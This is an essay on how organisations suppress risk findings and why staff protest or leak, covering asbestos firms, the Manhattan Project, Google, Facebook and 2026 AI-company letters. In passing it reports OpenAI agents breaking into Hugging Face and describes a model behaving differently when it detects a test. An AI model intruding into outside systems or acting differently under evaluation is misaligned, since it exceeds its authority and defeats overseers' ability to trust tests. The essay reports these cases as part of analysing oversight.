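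Smith published only part of what he knew. His 1955 paper in an industrial health journal was about lung disability in asbestos workers. Schepers says Smith also wrote a report briefly mentioning the 11 Quebec cancers, probably because he had learned that Schepers had already described them to the South African government. Smith never published six further lung cancer cases among current workers at the company and a neighbouring firm.

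### What each insider knew, and whom they could tell

Until Schepers arrived, hardly anyone had all the evidence. When he visited Quebec, Smith and Paul Cartier, the doctor at the neighbouring firm, told him that they did not think chrysotile caused cancer. They knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 workers, and the 11 cases at Saranac astonished them. The two doctors looked after current employees, while Sabourin, the association's lawyer, collected the cases of men who fell ill after they retired, because workers had begun to demand compensation for lung cancer. Cancer from asbestos usually takes decades to appear, so this division of work hid most of the danger from the doctors best placed to notice it. Sabourin kept the cancer cases from Smith at about the time Smith was advising the company to keep diagnoses from its workers. Sabourin himself had not heard about the mice.

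The same division affected later research. In 1958 two researchers working for the mining association reported 19 lung cancers among Quebec's working miners. By then the separate collection at Saranac had grown to more than 70 cases. Schepers thinks the two researchers probably never learned that the Saranac collection existed.

When Schepers returned from Quebec, the slides of the cancerous mice were missing from the files. Vorwald rebuked him for talking, and said that he himself had been reprimanded for letting "a foreigner" see such sensitive data. Brown then asked Schepers to withdraw his university thesis, which was also his report to the South African government, but Schepers had already posted it to Johannesburg. Brown flew there to get it back, which only made the officials more interested.

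Schepers could do this largely because of his employer. South Africa was considering compensation for asbestos workers with cancer and had sent him to find out about chrysotile. He had a duty to report, a salary that did not depend on the asbestos companies, and officials waiting for his answer. Gardner had none of these. No federal regulator had general authority over American workplaces until Congress passed a law in 1970, and the cancer institute he approached could award grants but could not clean up a factory. In Britain, the chief inspector of factories had official access to such cases and published them. His 1947 report found lung or pleural cancer in 13.2% of people with asbestosis, compared with 1.32% of those with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust.

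The contract is the documented reason for Gardner's silence. He may also have wanted a stronger experiment before going public, which would fit his grant application, but he left no known statement saying so. Vorwald is harder to excuse, because after he moved to a university, Schepers urged him to publish the second mouse study and told him that the contract no longer bound him. Vorwald died in 1976 without publishing it. Schepers points out that Vorwald had been an expert witness for the asbestos industry for almost three decades, and infers that he was protecting his sponsors. That is plausible, but Vorwald never explained why he didn't publish.

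Schepers's own record is mixed. He writes that he kept quiet in the United States after Vorwald's rebuke. As director, he gave the statistics from the second study to the sponsors rather than to a journal. He told the whole story only in 1995, from memory and from Gardner's notes, which a court had entrusted to him. He plainly revered Gardner and disliked what Vorwald had done, so his account of their motives needs more caution than his account of the mouse experiments.

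### How the facts came out

The first big break in the secrecy came without help from insiders. Irving Selikoff, a New York chest physician, studied members of the insulation workers' union, whose records showed who had joined and when. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) followed 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the 6.6 predicted by ordinary death rates. Of only 255 deaths in total, four were from mesothelioma. Deaths from most other cancers were close to normal, which made it unlikely that these men were simply less healthy than average. Selikoff could do this research without the companies' files because the deaths had happened outside company premises.

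The companies' papers became public after sick workers sued in the 1970s and courts made manufacturers hand over their files. A November 1978 news story, which Common Dreams (2024) reposted, reported that asbestos companies had quietly settled workers' claims years before they acknowledged the danger. In 1933, for example, Johns-Manville paid $30,000 on condition that the workers' lawyer never bring another asbestos case. According to the same story, the company apparently kept withholding diagnoses of asbestosis into the 1970s, long after Smith's memorandum.

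Lawyers assembled much of this record to prove what the companies knew, and the surviving copy of the Keasbey & Mattison letter bears a plaintiff's exhibit stamp. The record therefore favours damning documents, and it would hold no trace of a manager who argued for openness in conversation. Historians have worked from the same material. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concluded that the industry and many of its insurers systematically developed evidence on asbestos and cancer and suppressed it. A lawyer's blog, Schachtman Law's *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)*, attacks what it calls the litigation industry and argues that Selikoff was wrong on many issues. That criticism does little to weaken the 1964 death counts and does not change what Brown's correspondent wrote in 1948.

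| Finding | When insiders had it | When outsiders could read about it, at the latest | Longest likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns-Manville's confidential settlement | 1933 | 1978 | 45 years |
| Gardner's tumours in mice | 1943 | 1991 (his notes in 1995) | 48 years (52 for the notes) |
| The 11 Quebec cancers | 1944–46 | 1995 | About 50 years |
| The policy of not telling workers | 1949 | 1978 | 29 years |
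| The second mouse study | About 1954 | 1995 | About 41 years |

Some of these papers passed through courtrooms earlier, so the true delays may be shorter. The link between asbestos and cancer also became public much sooner than the companies' evidence for it. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts that the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge had already produced lung tumours in mice with chrysotile asbestos, and that in 1943 Germany made lung cancer with asbestosis eligible for compensation. An American medical journal's editorial, *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung* (1949), counted 23 cases since 1935 and noted that many investigators had until recently thought the connection was a coincidence. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll found 11 lung cancer deaths among 113 long-serving asbestos workers, compared with an expected 0.8.

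Johns-Manville could follow much of this research. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp*, a New Jersey Supreme Court opinion, Clifford (1986) records that an industry foundation had sent its members, including Johns-Manville, monthly digests of medical articles since 1937. Insulation workers were unlikely to read the digests or the journals. Schepers argues that Gardner's finding would have been unusually influential in the United States because the industry had always accepted his word on asbestos. Earlier publication would have made the danger much harder for American manufacturers to dispute, though it is hard to know how many lives it would have saved. Even specialists missed Gardner's finding. In the early 1970s a paper by Reeves and colleagues credited the first asbestos tumours in animals to Nordmann and Sorge, and the next to experiments that Lynch published in 1957.

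## Scientists and engineers who protested or leaked, from the Manhattan Project to Google and Facebook

Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb did so because they feared that Germany would build one first. Google and Facebook also attracted engineers who believed their work improved the world. Little suggests that Johns-Manville's doctors had joined an ordinary manufacturer for a cause. If a sense of mission makes people speak out, staff at the Manhattan Project, Google and Facebook should have done so more often than staff at Exxon or Johns-Manville.

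### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme that developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, compartmentalised the work so strictly that many workers did not know they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Everyone from scientists to construction workers signed a pledge of silence, and a propaganda campaign warned them against "loose talk".

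The Manhattan Project's official history, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), records over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who should not have had it. Most of these leaks seem to have been careless rather than deliberate. According to the same history, staff kept secrets largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Their sense of mission therefore supported secrecy, at least while they believed that the enemy might be ahead.

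In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project. Security officers responded with a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the accusation was false, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

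Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His colleagues did not know his reason, so they could hardly follow his example. From conversations before and after he left, Rotblat gathered that others with similar doubts had stayed most often because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no such doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat was looking back after about 40 years, and he was judging people who had made the opposite choice.

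### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The most organised opposition came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that the physicist James Franck formed a committee of scientists soon after news of this conclusion reached Chicago. They finished their reply on 11 June.

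Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wrote that they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that a surprise attack with the atomic bomb would set off an arms race and destroy the trust countries would need to control the weapon together. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations instead, in a desert or on a barren island.

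They also expected the secret to last only a few years. Physicists abroad already understood the basic science, and in peacetime the project's scientists would scatter to many colleges and research institutions and continue related work there. This was an early version of the argument that job moves weaken secrecy, although Franck and colleagues were thinking of what rival governments would learn.

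Robert Oppenheimer and three other senior scientists on an advisory panel rejected the proposal. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, then tried to reach President Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the 17 July version.

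Few people elsewhere had the chance to sign. Because the work was compartmentalised, only a small group at each site understood what the petition was about. At Oak Ridge, the military stopped people circulating it because it implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Edward Teller decided not to collect signatures. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945), he told Szilard that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". Much later he said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of helping, and that he was ashamed of it.

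Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist, who sent it to Groves through one of Groves's officers. Groves held it until August. An assistant in the office of the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it.

Groves had meanwhile written to Winston Churchill's science adviser, looking for evidence that Szilard had revealed secrets to the British, but found nothing he could use. The less famous signers had more to lose. Few of them continued in weapons work after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others objected to the work. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition from the original, found two later lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates they left the project. He concludes that officials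 used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, but the lists do not record their purpose.

None of the petitioners went to a newspaper before the bombing of Hiroshima. Doing so would have broken the law in wartime, and many still wanted the United States to win quickly. The public learned of the bomb from the government's announcement. Groves's system kept the project secret from American voters more successfully than from the Soviet Union, the government he most distrusted. Four men at Los Alamos gave the Soviets its secrets. Gibson, writing for the laboratory, names them as Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, who remained unknown to the public until 2019.

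The scientists had more influence once the bomb was no longer secret. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, asked officials to release it as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors removed several passages with no technical content. They inked out one sentence so heavily that he could not read it until 2014, when he used an original copy. It seems to have warned that other nations might come to see America as "a nascent Germany". Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission later in 1946, after scientists lobbied hard for it.

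### Google in 2018: Maven and Dragonfly

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. Google staff were already arguing about their company's role in it when reporters wrote about it in March 2018. In April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned.

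The signers knew what they were objecting to without seeing any secret documents, but leaks strengthened their case. Internal emails leaked to the press suggested that Google expected the work to grow far beyond the modest contract it had described to staff. In June the company said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

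The protest changed a decision at Google, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. The protest also showed managers how staff coordinated. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She said Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

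Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was developing for China. On 1 August 2018 the news site The Intercept published details from internal documents supplied by a source who objected to the project on moral grounds. Google planned to block websites and search terms related to human rights, democracy and peaceful protest.

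About 1,400 employees then signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical choices about their work. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned and wrote to American senators about the project. Google's privacy reviewers also objected when they discovered that the Dragonfly team was using search data from a Chinese website the company owned. The Intercept reported in December that losing that data had effectively halted development. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project. The leak made the letter and the political pressure possible, but the privacy reviewers may have done as much to stop the work.

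### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019, wanting to work on misinformation after conspiracy theories ended a close friendship of hers. She worked on a team that dealt with the platform's effects on elections and civic life, and she lost faith in the company after it broke up that team in late 2020. Before she left in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion on her computer screen. Any employee, whatever their job, could find and read much of this material.

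The documents Haugen copied included risk findings in the strict sense. According to an internal slide, Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that the results were better on the other 11 subjects in the same research. This was a fair criticism of how newspapers had used the figure. But Facebook had not published the research, so outsiders could argue about it only because Haugen had copied it.

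Haugen used several channels at once. She gave documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. With lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, she filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, alleging that Facebook had misled investors. Her lawyers also gave Congress redacted copies of the documents, which many other news organisations later obtained. She revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

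Haugen's complaints to the SEC helped protect her. Federal law forbids employers to retaliate against people who report suspected violations to the commission, and the commission's rules stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to block such reports. The law did not clearly protect her for giving the same papers to a newspaper. Facebook could have sued, but a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the documents, and the company told senators that it would not retaliate against her for speaking to Congress. Haugen had also already left the company, and she said that investments in cryptocurrency had made her financially secure, so her choice was much easier than it would have been for an employee with a family to support and no savings.

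Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first stories based on Haugen's documents. In 2023 dozens of American states sued its parent company, Meta, over harm to young users. Congress held hearings but passed no general law on the problems Haugen described. Managers restricted access to some safety discussion groups that had been open to all staff, so a later leaker would have found less to copy.

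### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its AI models, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors.

Staff at Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's rivals, wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. Nearly 100 were from OpenAI, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, so the great majority were from Google.

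The letter was meant to show employees of competing companies that they agreed, and it revealed no findings about risk. It argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand". A professional community that spans several companies is well suited to this kind of coordination.

OpenAI's leaders seemed to agree with the signers. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported on 27 February that Altman, the chief executive, said his company had the same limits. But he was already negotiating a contract with the Pentagon, which OpenAI announced that day. Current and former staff publicly criticised the contract, and many customers deleted the ChatGPT app. By Monday night the company had amended the terms to rule out domestic surveillance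 using data bought from commercial brokers, The Information reported. Altman and two colleagues also explained the deal to worried employees. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026).

The most detailed account of the campaign at Google is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by a research scientist who helped organise it. Turner describes posting a protest in an internal discussion channel and privately contacting the colleagues who reacted to it with a heart. About 250 signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean did publicly back Anthropic in a court brief. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and independent oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, referred him to senior policy staff,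 who never told him what they thought of the proposal.

Turner judges these colleagues harshly and leaves out what Dean told him over lunch, so readers cannot know how hard Dean tried in private. On 27 April, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter opposing classified military work (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

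The contract permits "any lawful government purpose". It states that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But legal experts quoted by The Decoder say these clauses do not bind the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. It never announced the contract to its staff. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of it, and Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 that night.

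Several people resigned, including Turner and a Google director who left in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Dean had left by August, but he has not publicly linked his decision to the contract. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She told the BBC that she is, in principle, barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared for their careers if they spoke. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays the interview and Google's reply that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

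### Why groups protest and individuals leak

In these cases, large groups mostly opposed uses of technology they already knew about. The two clearest revelations of hidden material, about Dragonfly and Facebook, depended on individuals who supplied documents.

The difference has practical causes. An organiser can collect a thousand signatures only if a thousand people know what the letter is about. If only six people know of a worrying test result, asking others to sign a letter about it means telling them first, and everyone who signs admits to having seen confidential information. An individual who has copies of the documents can leak them without anyone's agreement. The 2024 "right to warn" letter is consistent with this, since its 13 signers gave few details, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained.

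But leaks can lead to protests. The 1,400 people who protested against Dragonfly had learned about it from a leak, and news of Google's probable deal with the Pentagon had leaked before the April 2026 letter. Once one employee has broken the secrecy, many others can apply pressure without revealing anything themselves.

The dozens of scientists who signed the Chicago petition shared a secret of great public importance and disagreed with what the government meant to do, yet they took their objections only to the government. Wartime law and loyalty explain much of why they did not go public. Even so, widely shared knowledge and moral conviction were not enough to lead them to reveal the secret.

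The evidence for the pattern is thin where it bears most on risk findings. Only Haugen's case involved a company's own research into harm, since the Dragonfly documents exposed a business plan. These are also famous cases, so they leave out any leak that no newspaper printed. The safest conclusion is that many AI staff will oppose a decision they can see, as a thousand signatures on a letter about military contracts show. Those signatures are weak evidence about what six evaluators would do with an alarming result that nobody else has seen.

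### What gave staff leverage

| Protest | Could the employer easily do without the protesters? | Was the decision still open? | Public attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Largely, since the bomb was ready | Barely | None | No change |
| Project Maven, 2018 | No | Yes, the contract was due for renewal | Heavy | Google left the project |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | No | Yes, Google had not launched it | Heavy | Google ended the project |
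| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Unclear | Signed, but open to amendment | Heavy | Narrower terms on surveillance |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | More easily than in 2018 | Until the day of the last letter | Moderate | No visible change |

Scarce skills give staff leverage only while their employer still needs them. The Chicago physicists were among the few people who could have built the bomb, but they dated their petition the day after the first successful test. In 2018 Google was competing hard for engineers, but by 2026 technology companies had laid off many staff and hoped that AI would replace more. Employees told Nolan that this had reduced their leverage.

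Turner tried to get around the problem by focusing on one person, Dean, whom Google could not replace. He planned for Dean to threaten to leave, with several senior colleagues ready to support him. There is no sign that Dean made the threat, so the episode does not show whether it would have worked. The court brief added to Pentagon officials' worry that Google might pull out again, as it had in 2018. The brief may have delayed the deal, but it did not prevent it.

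Deadlines can help either protesting staff or their managers. Google could satisfy the Maven protesters by letting a contract expire. In 2026 the Pentagon's AI suppliers had until July to accept its terms, and the Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for refusing. Google's managers could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had signed, so a refusal would have lost the company business without keeping AI out of classified military work.

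Public attention is the most obvious difference between OpenAI and Google in 2026. Staff at both companies made the same demand in the same letter, but OpenAI also faced angry customers. It amended its contract within days, though it conceded only some of what the signers wanted. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI sells directly to millions of people who can leave, and Altman had just promised publicly to keep the limits.

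Haugen had hardly any of these advantages. Facebook had already broken up her team, she had resigned before the first story appeared, and there was no pending contract. But she had copies of the research, lawyers who knew which regulator to approach, and a newspaper willing to spend months on the material. Someone who wants to reveal a hidden risk finding may therefore need less bargaining power than a protest organiser, but far more access to documents.

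## Staff who joined AI companies because they fear the technology

Frances Haugen went to Facebook to work on a harm that already worried her, and she later copied the company's research on such harms. AI companies also employ people who joined because they fear the technology. If there are enough of them, any group of six evaluators who see an alarming test result will probably include at least one such person.

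### How common safety-motivated staff are

AI companies do not publish figures on why their staff joined, so the evidence is indirect and comes partly from how the companies describe themselves. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, Anthropic referred to its "mission and origin as a safety research lab". OpenAI said its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits everyone. Such statements probably attract applicants who are worried about AI, but both companies have grown enormously and now hire many people for ordinary commercial jobs.

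Some safety researchers come to AI companies through training programmes such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. A count of MATS alumni would leave out anyone who joined out of concern about AI but had no such training.

Safety teams are small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, compared the investment in safety roles to a "rounding error". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. When the Future of Life Institute asked for headcounts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but gave no numbers. Team size is a poor guide to motives, because people may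 do safety research out of interest in the work, and some of those who build the models may have joined out of concern.

Surveys show that the concern is widespread among AI researchers in general. Fortune (2026) reported that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean estimate from 2023 of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, but a few very high answers can raise a mean considerably.

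These surveys rarely sample company staff alone. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 international experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, not AI company staff in particular.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The company staff reported regular discussions of the subject at work, and some said their leaders encouraged them. Some also said that "deep believers" tended to leave universities for AI companies.

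The study does not show what share of staff are motivated by safety. The researchers invited 182 people, and those already worried about the subject may have been more willing to spend an hour on it. Someone who strongly believes in rapid progress may also be more excited than afraid.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest public sign of concern among company staff is the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees of several AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was for the US government to back international work on the technical tools and forms of governance "needed to deliberately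 pace the frontier of automated AI development", and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The count was 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, includes 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

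Many senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Signatories from OpenAI included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, also signed, as did Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement within hours, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that day.

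thezvi quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures at three companies by the number of staff LinkedIn showed for each. Trask's figures cover all staff. To estimate the share of research staff, we can multiply them by the fraction of signers who do research and divide by the fraction of all staff who do. If those fractions were 80% and one third, each figure would rise by a factor of 2.4.

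| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Rough share of research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 5% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 10% |

The two fractions are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. The total would be about 7% if half of all staff did research and about 17% if only a fifth did. The list isn't enough to resolve this, because many signers gave no job title and some are recruiters or salespeople. Some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind, for example in Google's cloud business, so DeepMind's staff is the wrong number to divide by. The LinkedIn figures are also doubtful, because Olson's total for four companies, from four months earlier, was less than half of Trask's for three.

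Even an exact figure would only measure support for a cautious request. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the comments that akrolsmir copied, most people explain why they signed, not why they took their jobs. One exception is Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, who writes of choosing a career in AI safety because advanced AI could go very well or very badly. Other safety-motivated staff may have refused to sign because they found the text too weak.

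Safety-motivated staff are probably a minority at most AI companies, though nobody knows how large a minority. Their share of the whole workforce matters less for secrecy than their share of the people who see risk findings, which is likely to be much higher because safety teams run many of the tests that produce those findings.

### What it means that executives signed too

Signing a letter takes little courage when the chief executive has also signed it. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI had endorsed a similar option before the letter appeared, and both companies made their support conditional on rivals stopping too. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web.

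Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) instead reports the remark as a claim about OpenAI's researchers. The difference matters because researchers who draft a text with friends at other companies may be acting on their own, while a company that edits its employees' petition is using it for its own purposes. Either way, the signers asked their employers for nothing, so the petition is much weaker evidence of independence than "We Will Not Be Divided", whose signers had asked their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

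The statement also had to be vague to attract so many signatories. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. The statement is a general warning and contains no findings about risk.

Still, there are some signs of independence. Sixty-two Meta employees signed the statement, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained on the day it appeared that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Signing was somewhat less risky for them because Meta AI's chief scientist had also signed. A few people went further in their comments. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI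 smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal".

Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers rather than trouble with their managers. But if nearly a quarter stayed anonymous on a letter their leaders supported, far fewer would publicly demand that a company release a test result it wanted to keep secret.

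### How concern about risk could lead staff to speak

Safety-motivated staff are more likely than their colleagues to recognise when a finding indicates risk. Dotiwalla explains in a comment that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well "when it matters". Someone who has thought about this problem would take it as a serious warning if a model acted differently when it detected a test, while a colleague who hasn't might blame a badly designed test.

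Staff who joined because they fear the technology are also more likely to care about people outside the company who could be harmed. At Johns-Manville, the danger was mainly to workers who breathed the asbestos dust, and Kenneth Smith could advise silence without risking his own health. Many AI staff think a disaster would harm them and their families too. An anonymous Google employee wrote of wanting a world in which their children could have "a full life".

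Finally, they may accept personal sacrifices that others would not. Suppose an employee believes that revealing a finding would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save about 8,000 lives on average, and losing a job looks small in comparison. Nobody can measure so small a change in probability, but a person who reasons this way has a much stronger motive to speak than someone who thinks only about a career. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that at least one signer, Jacob Coxon, later gave up a job.

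The same calculation can also justify silence. If the employee also believes that the scandal would help a reckless rival, and so raise the chance of extinction by two in a million, keeping quiet would save lives on balance. Concern about risk makes staff care about the consequences of speaking, so whether they speak depends on what they expect those consequences to be.

### How the same concern could keep staff quiet

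Many staff think it would be worse if a rival took the lead. Amodei has warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than American companies do. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed the statement but wrote that the United States should not slow down while competitors advance. On this view, a damaging leak slows only the company it concerns and lets a less careful one move ahead.

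But revealing a finding is different from stopping work, and a danger in one company's model is often relevant to the others. After the Hugging Face break-in became public, thezvi argued that Anthropic and other companies should check whether they had similar problems. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A week later, more than a thousand people across competing companies signed the statement. OpenAI had made that disclosure itself, and a leak might have had a different effect, but the case shows that bad news about one company can make its rivals more cautious.

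Others believe they do more good by staying. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". The comment helps explain why someone on such a team would hesitate to speak out, though Perez was not defending secrecy. If the company dismisses a whistleblower, the team loses a skilled person during urgent work, and the replacement may care less about safety.

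Influence inside a company is a good reason to stay through ordinary disagreements. It is a weaker reason when a finding is grave, because influence does little for the public if the employee never uses it. There will always be another urgent model to work on, so the right moment to speak may never come. Martin Hoffert's years of work with Exxon did not bring the change he hoped for. Staff could guard against waiting too long by deciding in advance which results would make them go outside the company.

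For some kinds of detail, the strongest of the four arguments is that publication could help attackers or competitors. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities, which, without proper safeguards, could allow large-scale cyberattacks. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wanted outside oversight to cover private models "while protecting sensitive data". But companies can easily cite security when their reasons are commercial. When Field and colleagues asked whether companies would keep their most advanced research models to themselves, competitive advantage was given as a reason to do so in 12 interviews, and security in six.

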